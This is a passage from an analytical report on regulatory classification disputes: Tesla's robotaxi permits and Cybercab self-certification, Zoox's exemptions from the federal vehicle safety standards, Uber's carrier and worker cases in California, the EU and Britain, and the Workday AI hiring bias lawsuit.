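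Tesla also opened a paid ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025, using the same software with a human driver in each car. It relied on an ordinary state permit for carrying passengers with a driver. The classification of the cars matters far more to this business than a $150 fee. If they were autonomous test vehicles, Tesla could not charge for rides under a test permit, because the California DMV's testing rules let members of the public ride in such vehicles only if nobody pays.

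The DMV pursued Tesla over its advertising and did not challenge the classification. The case was about whether Tesla had broken the rules, not whether they applied to it. From May 2021 Tesla had advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations against Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had defended itself partly by saying that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016. The judge found the terms misleading and wrote that the naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

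The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturer and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, issued on December 16, 2025. It permanently stayed the manufacturer suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to fix its use of "Autopilot" or face the dealer suspension. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name "Full Self-Driving". On February 17, 2026, the department announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so neither suspension would take effect.

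The outcome strengthened Tesla's position on permits. The DMV's case depended on the finding that cars with these features could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either when the advertisements appeared or at the time of the decision. Tesla gives the same reason for not needing a test permit for them. Proving that its cars could drive themselves would have helped Tesla's defence on advertising but given the DMV grounds to demand permits.

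The DMV again relied on licences, this time ones that Tesla could not do without, but nearly five years passed between the first advertisements in the case and the change in marketing, compared with one week for Uber. Much of the difference comes from the procedure, because the DMV revoked Uber's registrations before any hearing, while Tesla got a full hearing and kept selling cars throughout.

In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, Tesla said that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. It asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. The suit still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. In a separate private case, a federal appeals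 court in October threw out an order that had let California customers bring class actions over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). That ruling leaves the DMV's decision in place.

### Supervised Cybercabs in New York

Tesla designed the two-seat Cybercab to carry passengers without a driver, steering wheel or pedals. Whether that version meets federal safety standards is a separate dispute. In late summer 2026, New Yorkers began to notice Cybercabs in Manhattan and Brooklyn with a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat. Tesla had not told the city's transportation department about the cars, and officials there contacted the company after spotting them, according to *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026).

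Companies need city and state approval to test autonomous vehicles in New York City. A department spokesman, Vincent Barone, said that Tesla did not need a permit because it was testing a Level 2 system, which requires a person to pay attention at all times. Waymo also kept a person behind the wheel throughout its tests, but it had needed permits from both the city and the state because, the department said, its Level 4 cars can perform the whole driving task themselves.

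This is close to the argument that the California DMV rejected in 2016. Under Smith's test of purpose, the Cybercabs look more like Uber's Volvos than like a customer's Tesla. Tesla was not yet offering rides to New Yorkers, so nobody was in the cars simply to get somewhere, and it was advertising jobs in Queens for "AI safety operators" and "data collection supervisors". Tesla can reply that the software is the supervised product it already sells, which the city lets any Tesla owner use. The city accepted a classification based on what the system requires of its driver today, without asking what Tesla was building the car to do. A spokesman gave the city's position, which does not bind a court, and New York's rules differ from California's.

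Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told Khalifeh that Tesla had "deliberately confused the market" by creating the illusion of an automated driving system it did not yet have. If he is right that Tesla did not yet have such a system, the city correctly classified its technology as Level 2.

Waymo's experience gives other companies little reason to seek a permit voluntarily. It filed ten reports and met the department more than 20 times, but Governor Kathy Hochul then withdrew her support for a bill that would have let it launch outside New York City. The transport analyst Bruce Schaller speculated that Tesla might be trying to build a base of supporters for its service before regulators act, as Uber did in the city a decade earlier.

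### Driverless cars in Nevada

Tesla cannot make the driver-assistance argument for a paid ride with nobody in the driver's seat. On June 5, 2026, it applied to the Nevada Transportation Authority to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. An interim order of July 27 allowed ten. Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, reported that the order limited them to the Las Vegas Strip corridor and barred passenger trips on roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour and pickups at the main airport. It also required "appropriate human supervision" and a report of any crash or system failure within five working days.

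The authority replaced the limit of ten on August 20, when it approved up to 5,000 Tesla vehicles for the first 12 months, and up to 1,000 each for Waymo and another operator, Aviari. The approval covers the whole county, but the companies need separate permission to serve the airport. Nevada Department of Business and Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026) explains that the authority would issue each permit only after its staff had verified that the company met the conditions, which include vehicle inspections, insurance and submission of fares. Any change to the approved area or operating limits needs prior approval. Tesla said at the meeting that it had no immediate plan to put all 5,000 cars on the road, according to *特斯拉获内华达州批准，可部署最多5000辆Robotaxi* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

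Tesla got approval in eleven weeks, which makes it hard to argue that requiring prior approval must delay a company for years. A quick approval does not show that the cars are safe, and expanding from ten cars to 5,000 in under four weeks left little time to learn from the smaller fleet.

California's rules still treat supervised and driverless cars very differently. Khalifeh's inclusion of California among the states where Tesla has launched driverless rides is doubtful, because such a service would need permits beyond those for a car with a driver, and Tesla had logged no autonomous test miles there the year before. The California DMV has since addressed Uber's argument directly by defining "autonomous mode" to cover a car that drives itself "with or without a human actively supervising". Tesla's software remains outside the permit system as long as it counts as driver assistance.

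The regulator can still restrict companies inside that system. In November 2026 Waymo pulled its cars from freeways across the United States after California barred them from freeways in the state (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). When a Tesla owner uses supervised software on the same roads, the DMV has no autonomous-vehicle permit to restrict. Uber, which had abandoned its own self-driving programme after the Tempe crash and a trade secrets lawsuit, returned to testing in the Bay Area that month (Maxwell, *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area*, 2026). It could not repeat its argument from 2016 because the cars now had no driver.

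## Federal safety standards for cars without a steering wheel

A state permit lets a company run cars without drivers, but the cars must also meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA writes and enforces. Some of these standards require equipment that only a human driver would use, such as a brake pedal. Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, both built cars without pedals or a steering wheel, and each certified that its car met every standard that applied to it. Zoox accepted an exemption after arguing with NHTSA for three years. Tesla began selling rides in its Cybercab in September 2026 without an exemption.

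### How a maker certifies a car

The system dates from a 1966 statute, which defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for the performance of a vehicle or its equipment. Standard 104 covers windshield wipers, for instance, and Standard 135 covers the brakes of cars and other light vehicles. Nobody may sell a vehicle or put it into interstate commerce unless it meets all applicable standards and carries a certificate saying so. The maker issues the certificate itself, as a label on the car, and sends NHTSA no evidence. The main limit on this freedom is that a company may not certify a car if, "in exercising reasonable care", it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. This rule appears in NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, a set of compulsory questions from September 2022.

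Zoox (2022) described its certification process in its reply. Passenger cars and trucks have different standards, so it first chose a vehicle type, "passenger car". It then went through the passenger car standards one by one to decide which requirements applied to its design. When it tested the car, it used NHTSA's published tests as written for twenty standards, made minor adjustments for four, and devised its own way of applying the controls for three.

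A carmaker must certify that each vehicle meets all applicable federal safety standards. If it correctly concludes that a requirement does not apply to a car, it can leave out the equipment that requirement calls for and still certify the car truthfully.

### Whether the brake standard binds a car with no driver

Under Standard 135, the service brakes, which slow a moving car, "shall be activated by means of a foot control." The standard also requires a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. NHTSA confirmed to Commercial Carrier Journal that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal (*DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*).

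The wording of some standards gives the maker of a driverless car a reasonable argument that some of their requirements do not apply. Standard 101 requires certain controls to be "operable by the driver", and federal regulations define a driver as the occupant "seated immediately behind the steering control system". The maker of a car with no steering control can plausibly say that the car has no driver in the legal sense, so nobody has to be able to operate those controls.

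The brake sentence leaves much less room for this argument, because it does not mention a driver and has no exception. The wiper standard is just as direct: "Each vehicle shall have a power-driven windshield wiping system." Both require equipment regardless of who or what drives the car.

Zoox therefore argued that Congress had told NHTSA to regulate performance and leave design to the makers, and that NHTSA had often read old wording flexibly to accommodate new technology. Its best example was a 1999 NHTSA letter about hybrid cars whose engines stop and restart automatically. A literal reading of Standard 102 prohibited this feature. NHTSA wrote that it would update the standard and, until then, apply the relevant sentence only when the driver started the engine. In 2016, NHTSA similarly decided that the phrase "service brake to be depressed" in Standard 114 allowed the car to apply the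 brake itself.

In each of these letters, NHTSA itself chose to read a rule flexibly. Zoox applied the same reasoning to its own car without such a letter. Zoox also cited NHTSA's 2020 notice, which lets a maker certify a car even if the agency cannot run the official test on it. The notice helps when a car meets a requirement in a way the test does not anticipate, but not when the car lacks the required part. NHTSA had said in 2020 that a maker could not certify a car without a brake pedal.

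The argument about performance concerns whether the rule is valid. If Congress allowed NHTSA to set only performance standards, a rule requiring a foot control might be unlawful for every car, but it would not follow that the rule exempts cars without drivers. NHTSA has the stronger reading of Standard 135, though its case is weaker for the standards that mention a driver. Zoox settled before any court had to choose between the readings.

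### Zoox's three years under its own certificate

Zoox certified its first car on June 30, 2022, and announced this in July. The car is box-shaped, can drive in either direction, and has no driving controls. Zoox had told NHTSA in the spring that it intended to certify the car and had invited officials to visit.

In an order sent on September 6, NHTSA asked Zoox to say under oath whether it contended that any standard did not apply because the car had no human driver or because controls were missing. The agency also quoted a remark Zoox had made on Twitter about windshield wipers: "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue." Failing to answer could cost the company $24,423 a day, up to about $122 million, and anyone who falsified an answer risked prison.

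Zoox, which had certified its vehicle as a passenger car, replied on November 7. The public version set out the company's general legal theory, but most of the answers to individual questions were blacked out, so outsiders could not see which requirements Zoox had decided to disregard.

NHTSA (2023) opened an investigation of Zoox on March 3, 2023. It covered one car at first and 64 by the time the agency closed it. Investigators inspected two of the cars, and in December 2024 they gave Zoox a report listing multiple apparent noncompliances. Zoox was already operating on public roads and continued to do so. In March 2025 it told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the discussions concerned mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a foot-operated brake, which it said made sense only for cars with human drivers. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told the paper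 that Zoox was "willing to bend the rules to make progress".

In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), submitted on June 5, Zoox still maintained that it had certified its cars in good faith under "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards. It pointed out that NHTSA had already accepted that a car need not have a driver's seat or certain manual controls. Zoox argued that this made the remaining requirements ambiguous and that NHTSA could have resolved the ambiguity by issuing an interpretation. NHTSA held that only an exemption would suffice.

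NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption on August 4, 2025, on condition that the company remove or cover every statement that its cars complied with all applicable standards. The exemption covered the cars under investigation except for some 2023 models, which Zoox had taken off public roads. NHTSA (2025) recorded no fine in its report closing the investigation, but called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the cars instead of seeking an available exemption.

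NHTSA's criticism is a little unfair given the options Zoox had in 2022. Until April 2025, the agency gave demonstration exemptions, the kind Zoox eventually received, only to imported automated vehicles, exempting 347 between 2016 and 2024. An American builder could apply for a commercial exemption, but the outcome was uncertain. According to CBT News, General Motors cited regulatory uncertainty as one reason for abandoning the Origin, which also lacked manual controls. Even so, Zoox could have applied for the commercial exemption in 2022 and kept its cars on private tracks while it waited.

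### What the exemptions allowed

NHTSA took two months to decide on the demonstration exemption and attached 28 conditions. In its letter, NHTSA (2025) barred Zoox from keeping fare revenue and limited it to 50 cars at a time until it had filed a month of data and met with officials. The cars could operate only in listed areas, at no more than 25 miles an hour in San Francisco, and had to stay off the road in heavy rain or strong wind. A trained employee had to be ready to stop any car remotely. Zoox had to report a crash within one business day and tell passengers before they boarded that the car was exempt from federal standards. NHTSA could revoke the permission at its discretion.

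To charge for rides, Zoox needed a commercial exemption, which it requested on August 22, 2025. The law allows one if, for example, meeting the standards would prevent the maker from selling a car at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) lists the eight standards from which Zoox sought partial relief, including those on brakes, wipers, rear visibility, lamps, window glass and protecting passengers in a crash. Zoox acknowledged in the application that its car lacked the brake pedal that Standard 135 requires.

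NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox's request for an exemption, which runs from July 31, 2026, to July 31, 2028. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 cars in each of the two years but cannot sell them to the public. NHTSA uses separate authorizations to set where and how the cars may operate, and it can widen these as the technology matures. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management (2026) that the agency could "pull the exemption" if it saw major safety problems. Smart Cities Dive reported that Zoox still had to satisfy regulators in Nevada and California before charging passengers there.

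The decision took a little over eleven months. That is slow for a start-up with limited cash, but Zoox's owner, Amazon, can afford to wait, and Zoox already had permission to run its demonstration fleet in the meantime.

### The Cybercab in Austin

Tesla self-certified the Cybercab and told NHTSA. On September 3, 2026, it sent dozens of the cars onto the streets of Austin, Texas, as Fortune (2026) reported. NHTSA opened an investigation the same day and announced it the next. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the number of cars is about 1,000, and a central question is how far Tesla's certification depended on deciding that some standards were "inapplicable".

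A week later, on September 10, the agency sent Tesla an order with 21 requests. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), Tesla had to list every requirement it had decided did not apply and justify each decision. It also had to disclose any sign that the cars failed a standard, even from a test it considered invalid. NHTSA quoted the sentence about foot controls in Standard 135 and asked how a car with no pedal could satisfy it. A responsible officer had to swear that the answers were complete and accurate.

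Tesla's answers were due on September 30. It asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. Tesla replied, but Rivers (2026) reported on November 6 in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* that the public version is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information. Zoox had also asked for confidentiality in 2022, but it published several pages of legal reasoning. The investigation still appeared to be open in early December 2026, with no public finding for or against Tesla.

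### Tesla's likely argument and NHTSA's answer

Tesla has said publicly that the Cybercab complies with the federal standards and needs no exemption. Its reasoning has to be inferred from Zoox's 2022 letter and the questions NHTSA asked.

Tesla probably argues, as Zoox did, that requirements meant for a human driver do not apply to a car that will never have one. A foot control exists so that a person can stop the car, so Tesla could say that a car whose software can stop it within the required distance has met the safety need behind the rule. NHTSA's publicity lends this argument some support, since Morrison has described the agency as tearing down "pointless barriers" to new designs.

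NHTSA's questions suggest another possible argument, that a car with a plug-in brake pedal during certification had a foot control at the relevant time. The agency described the Cybercab as lacking "permanently attached" controls and asked whether a person could drive it with temporary ones. It also asked whether Tesla had relied on such controls to certify the car. Cybercabs with steering wheels had appeared in New York that summer, so the idea is plausible.

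This argument creates a problem because federal law prohibits making required safety equipment inoperative. Tesla could hardly remove the temporary pedal before picking up passengers if the car needed it to comply, and the pedal adds nothing to Tesla's case if the car did not need it. NHTSA asked Tesla to explain how removing the equipment could be lawful, but its questions do not establish that Tesla used temporary controls to certify the car.

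NHTSA responds to the general argument that a plan to change a rule does not suspend it. When it announced the investigation, NHTSA said it was rewriting standards on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, but that until it finished, "existing standards remain in force". Its proposal on brakes also describes the change as eliminating a mandate, which suggests that the mandate already covers these cars. Tesla could respond that agencies sometimes amend a rule only to clarify it, but that response is weaker because NHTSA took the opposite position in 2020 and again in the Zoox case.

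Tesla would also struggle to claim that it lacked fair notice of the brake rule, for the same reason. That claim might be stronger for standards that refer to a driver, where NHTSA's public position is less explicit. *Loper Bright* may help Tesla less here than in a dispute over a statute, because the foot control requirement comes from a regulation.

Tesla may not need to win the legal argument. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* suggests the company is betting either that its reading of the rules will survive or that Washington will change them before the disagreement matters. On an earnings call, Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, described "a great relationship" with Morrison and said the company had been open with the agency about the Cybercab for years. In the decision model's terms, Tesla gains from every month before enforcement takes effect and has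 reason to expect a more favourable rule by then.

In Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too*, Rob Grant, a former executive at the self-driving company Cruise, argues that the Zoox exemption gives Tesla further help. He cites NHTSA's statements that no federal standard measures how well the software drives and that the agency could not demand a higher level of driving safety when deciding on an exemption. Grant concludes that doubts about Tesla's camera-only system should not prevent the company from certifying the car. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve the problem of the missing pedal. Zoox needed an exemption from Standard 135 because NHTSA considers that the standard applies.

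### How many cars each route allows

| Route | Federal limit on numbers | Cars involved | Federal limit on fares |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Zoox's own certificate, 2022–2025 | None | 64 | None |
| Zoox's demonstration exemption, 2025–2026 | Listed cars only, at first 50 at a time | 105 by July 2026 | No revenue from fares |
| Zoox's commercial exemption, 2026–2028 | 2,500 in each 12 months | 105 at the start | None |
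| Tesla's own certificate, from 2026 | None | About 1,000 | None |

The Tesla figure is NHTSA's estimate of the number of cars covered by the investigation, only some of which were carrying passengers at the launch. The estimate is more than nine times the number of cars Zoox had when it received its commercial exemption.

The federal exemption's cap of 2,500 cars a year does not limit Zoox yet. The company would have to expand greatly to reach 2,500 cars, let alone the 5,000 it may deploy over two years. The cap would be far too low for Tesla's plans. Elon Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs, and deploying the first million at 2,500 a year would take 400 years. Nevada's approval alone covers twice as many Tesla vehicles in its first year as a federal exemption would allow. Congress would have to raise the cap because it is set by statute.

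This gives Tesla a much stronger reason than Zoox had to insist that it needs no exemption. It also makes a compromise harder, because Zoox could give up its certificate and keep running almost the same business, while Tesla would have to shrink its plans or wait for new rules.

### Rewriting the standards

NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) asked the public how the agency could test cars without manual controls against its existing standards. In 2022 NHTSA finished updating 13 standards on protecting people in a crash and added a definition of "manually operated driving controls". Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the agency's current work depends on this definition, because it lets NHTSA write an exception for cars that have no such controls without changing the rules for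 other cars.

During 2026 the agency proposed exceptions of this kind for gear displays, windshield defrosters and wipers, and tyre information placards. The brake proposal followed in June. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, it would drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human is meant to drive. Those vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, under a different test procedure. A self-driving car that kept its manual controls would have to meet all the existing requirements.

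Public comment on the brake proposal closed on July 27, 2026. In September NHTSA said it had begun work on eight sets of changes and looked forward to finishing them "in the coming months". By early December it did not appear to have issued a final rule on brake controls or on the other equipment covered by the 2026 proposals.

A final brake rule would remove the clearest objection to new Cybercabs but leave other questions open. Of the eight standards from which Zoox needed relief, NHTSA had published proposals by June for only three: brakes, wipers and defrosters. Work on lighting and mirrors had begun. A new rule would also not change whether Tesla had correctly certified the cars it had already built, so their status could remain in doubt. NHTSA says it has separately planned a change that would let its administrator extend an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect.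 That might allow Tesla to get its existing cars exempted, although the cap would still apply.

None of these standards tests whether a car detects a pedestrian or obeys a traffic light. NHTSA has supervised how Zoox's cars drive mainly through the conditions on the company's exemptions, which restrict where the cars go and require regular reports. A company that certifies its own car avoids those conditions, although NHTSA can still investigate defects and order recalls. The agency expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once it has rewritten the standards, which would end the conditions too. It has withdrawn AV STEP, a programme it proposed in January 2025 for evaluating automated vehicles.

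NHTSA is working with technical experts on the first standards for how well automated vehicles drive, which Axios expects to take about three years. The pedal requirement could be gone within months, well before any federal test of the driving software. Cathy Chase, who leads a highway safety group, complained to Axios that the government was favouring mass deployment before there was evidence that the cars were safe.

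## Platforms and software vendors that say someone else is the regulated party

Unlike Tesla and Zoox, which never denied that they manufactured their cars, some companies accept that a law covers an activity but say that their customers or users carry it out. Taxi laws regulate whoever carries passengers and employment laws regulate employers, and these companies say they only supply software to those parties. Uber made this argument in California, Spain and Britain, and makers of AI hiring software now make it in American courts. Judges and regulators have usually asked how much of the regulated activity the company controls and paid little attention to what it calls itself.

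### Uber and the California carrier permit

In October 2010 Uber was a small company called UberCab, whose iPhone app let people in San Francisco book limousines and town cars. California required businesses that carried passengers in such cars to hold a charter-party carrier permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which checks their insurance and drivers. UberCab had no permit, and on October 19 the commission sent it a cease-and-desist notice. The city's transport agency sent a similar letter.

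Uber's chief executive, Ryan Graves, told VentureBeat that the company was only "facilitating a connection" between passengers and limousine drivers, who already held state licences. He said the service would stay open while Uber talked to the agencies. Uber's only concession was to drop "Cab" from its name, because the agencies had complained that it was advertising itself as a taxi service.

Graves had a reasonable point about the drivers, since booking through an app doesn't make a licensed driver less qualified. But the agencies also objected that Uber charged by the mile and collected the money, which a company that only supplied software to limousine firms would not need to do.

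The commission took two years to impose a penalty. On November 14, 2012, it fined Uber and its rivals Lyft and SideCar $20,000 each, as it announced in *CPUC Cites Passenger Carriers Lyft, SideCar, and Uber $20,000 Each* (2012). The violations included having no proof of liability insurance on file and failing to enrol drivers in drug testing. These are a carrier's duties, so the commission was treating the companies as carriers. Uber's fine came to about $800 for each month since the 2010 notice. The company had already raised $1.25 million from investors when it received that notice, so the penalty gave it little reason to stop.

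Uber appealed, then settled in January 2013. The settlement let it keep operating if it required the limousine firms to carry proper insurance and obey airport rules, kept records of their trips, and let the commission inspect its books.

In its *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (September 2013), the California Public Utilities Commission rejected Uber's argument that it was not a carrier and that state and federal law shielded internet services from this kind of regulation. The commission replied that it was regulating the rides, not the app, and that how a passenger books a ride does not change the service she receives. It compared Uber to a limousine company's dispatch office.

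Uber preferred to compare itself with Google, which had not become an electricity company by offering PowerMeter, a tool that showed households how much power they used. The commission pointed out that Google took no money from PowerMeter's users, whereas Uber collected the fare, kept a share and passed on the rest. It conceded that the comparison might have fit better if Uber had shown customers only a map of available cars.

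The commission also worried that passengers could be left uninsured. If a limousine driver used Uber's method of calculating fares instead of the one the permit rules required, the driver's insurer might refuse to pay after a crash. The commission expected Uber to refuse too, arguing that it was only an app and that the driver was already insured. It gave Uber 30 days to prove it had at least $1 million of coverage per incident.

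Lyft and SideCar argued instead that passengers' payments were voluntary, so their drivers did not carry people "for compensation". The commission cited its own 1965 decision about a skating rink owner who wanted to drive customers there without a permit. In that case, it had found that even free rides counted as carrying people for compensation, because they brought the rink more business.

The decision created a new kind of carrier, the transportation network company, which connects passengers with people driving their own cars. The company itself has to hold the permit, check drivers' criminal records, train them and carry insurance. By then Uber had added such a service, UberX, to its limousine business. When the commission published a draft of the rules in July, Uber welcomed it in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013) as confirmation that its core business could continue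 unchanged.

Uber sought the permit through a subsidiary, Rasier-CA, formed less than two weeks before the decision. Rasier-CA applied in January 2014 and received the permit on April 7, almost three and a half years after the first notice. The commission's proposed *Decision on Phase III.B. Tracks II and IV Issues* (2018) found that Rasier-CA had no employees and that Uber's staff investigated its complaints and safety incidents. It concluded that Uber controlled the subsidiary so completely that Uber should register too. Uber had lost its argument that only its drivers were carriers, but for several years it could still name a subsidiary as the regulated party.

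The uncertainty also protected Uber from private lawsuits. In 2018 a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of a class action by taxi drivers who said Uber had taken their business while operating without a carrier's licence. According to Justia's *Goncharov v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, the court reasoned that finding Uber liable would interfere with the commission's continuing work on the rules.

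By 2026 the dispute had shifted to compliance. The commission's *Resolution TEB-001* (2026) describes Uber itself as a transportation network company and sets out a $3.5 million penalty agreement over vehicle inspections between 2019 and 2022.

### Elite Taxi and the test of decisive influence

In Barcelona, Uber connected passengers with non-professional drivers who used their own cars. Neither the drivers nor Uber had the licences that local taxi rules required. Elite Taxi, an association of professional drivers, sued Uber's Spanish company in October 2014 for unfair competition, and the Barcelona court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to classify the service.

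Uber said it provided an "information society service", which EU law defines as one normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the customer's individual request. A member state can restrict such a service from another member state only on limited grounds and after following a set procedure. Uber ran its app from the Netherlands, so this classification would have given it substantial protection, which transport services do not have, against Spanish licensing rules.

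In *Asociación Profesional Élite Taxi v Uber Systems Spain SL* (2017), the court accepted that connecting a driver with a passenger is, in principle, a separate service from driving the passenger somewhere. An app that does only the first can be an information society service. The court gave two reasons for treating Uber differently:

- Uber's app created the market. Without it, these drivers would not have offered rides and passengers would not have used them.
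- Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions of the ride. It set at least the maximum fare, took the passenger's payment before paying the driver, and could exclude drivers whose cars or conduct fell short.

The court therefore treated the app as part of a single service whose main component was transport. It did not say how much influence is decisive, or whether an app needs to meet both conditions. An app that passes bookings to licensed taxis, which had customers before the app existed, would probably not meet the first. If it also let the taxis set their own fares, it would have a good case that it does not meet the second.

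The association had waited more than three years for the judgment, which left each member state free to regulate services like Uber's, subject to the general rules of the EU treaties. This removed Uber's main defence against national taxi laws, but the judgment did not order Uber to stop or decide what licence it needed. Delano's *Uber transport service can be regulated* called it a blow to Uber's plans to expand services that let anyone with a car collect passengers.

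### Uber's drivers in Britain

In Britain the dispute was over employment law, which entitles a "worker" to the minimum wage and paid leave, even without being a full employee. Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, who had driven for Uber in London, claimed these rights. Uber replied that the drivers were independent businesses working for their passengers.

Uber's contracts supported that account. In them, Uber described each driver as a company "in the business of providing transportation services", stated that the driver contracted directly with the passenger, and presented its London subsidiary as a booking agent. After each trip, Uber's app created an invoice from the driver to the passenger, but Uber never sent it to the passenger.

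The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Uber's case in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021). Lord Leggatt, who wrote the judgment, found no evidence that the drivers had authorised the London subsidiary to act as their agent. He also doubted that London's licensing law allowed the arrangement Uber described. Anyone who accepts a private hire booking needs an operator's licence, and only the subsidiary had one. If the drivers had accepted bookings on their own account, as Uber's contracts implied, they would probably have broken the law.

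That was enough to decide the case, but Leggatt also addressed the contracts more generally. A judge in the court below had dissented in Uber's favour, arguing that a tribunal may disregard a written contract only if it is inconsistent with how the parties actually worked. Leggatt replied that the right to a minimum wage comes from a statute, so the court had to interpret the statute. Its purpose is to protect people who cannot negotiate their terms, and starting from a contract that Uber's lawyers had drafted would give Uber "power to determine for itself whether or not the legislation" protected its drivers. The statutes also void any clause whose object is to exclude their protection.

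The court instead asked how much control Uber had over the drivers while they worked, and emphasised five findings:

- **Pay:** Uber set the fares and decided how much to deduct. A driver could charge less than the app's fare, but only at his own expense.
- **Terms:** Uber wrote the contracts with both drivers and passengers.
- **Choice of trips:** Drivers did not learn the destination until they had picked up the passenger. Uber warned those who accepted too few requests and could log them off for ten minutes.
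- **Performance:** Uber vetted the cars, recommended the routes and could remove experienced drivers whose average rating stayed below 4.4 out of 5.
- **Customers:** Uber stopped drivers from exchanging contact details with passengers, so a driver could not build up a clientele.

Some evidence favoured Uber, since drivers supplied their own cars, chose their hours and could work for competitors. The court held that this freedom did not change their status once they had chosen to work. Uber also argued that the control required by licensing rules should carry less weight. Leggatt answered that if the law required that much control, this tended to show that the company could not lawfully act as a mere agent.

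Under the ruling, the drivers were entitled to be treated as workers whenever they had the app switched on, were in the area where they held a licence and were willing to accept trips. Uber had wanted to count only the time with a passenger in the car. According to Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, Uber first responded that the ruling covered only a small group of drivers from 2016 and that its business had changed since then. The following month it announced it would treat all its British drivers as workers, but it guaranteed the minimum wage only from when they accepted a trip.

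### Workday as an agent of employers

The argument looks stronger when a vendor sells software to established businesses. Uber's drivers were individuals who depended on its app, whereas a company that buys hiring software has its own jobs and recruiters, and clear duties under employment law. If the software discriminates, a rejected applicant can sue the employer.

Workday sells software to employers across the United States, including tools that score and rank job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023 after employers that used its system repeatedly rejected him. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Much of the case concerns disparate impact, in which a practice disproportionately harms a protected group even if nobody intended it to.

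Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that the plaintiff, Mobley, did not claim that Workday was his employer or prospective employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco considered two other grounds for applying the law to the company. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that she rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing in the complaint supported the claim that it recruited candidates for employers.

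Mobley's other theory was that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and a human screening firm can be such an agent. Lin found the theory plausible because Workday's customers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional hiring task of deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance. It made no difference that software did the work. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley.

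Lin did not find that Workday is anyone's agent, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Workday can still try to prove that employers set the criteria and make the decisions themselves. Whether it acts as an agent may vary by customer, since one recruiter might read every application while another reads only the twenty top-ranked ones.

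Suing the vendor is much more practical for applicants, because someone rejected by fifty companies would otherwise need fifty lawsuits, and no single employer could see the whole pattern of rejections. On May 16, 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to pursue his age claim on behalf of other applicants nationwide. *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that she found he had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believed the order was the first of its kind in the country in a case about AI hiring and age.

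The group is technically a collective, which people have to opt in to join, whereas a class action usually includes everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out. The collective covers applicants aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's system and allegedly did not receive a "recommendation" from it, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. BriefGlance's *AI on Trial* (2026) reported that it covered applications made since September 24, 2020, and that people had until March 7, 2026, to join. Millions may have been eligible. The certification is preliminary, requires little evidence and does not cover the race and disability claims.

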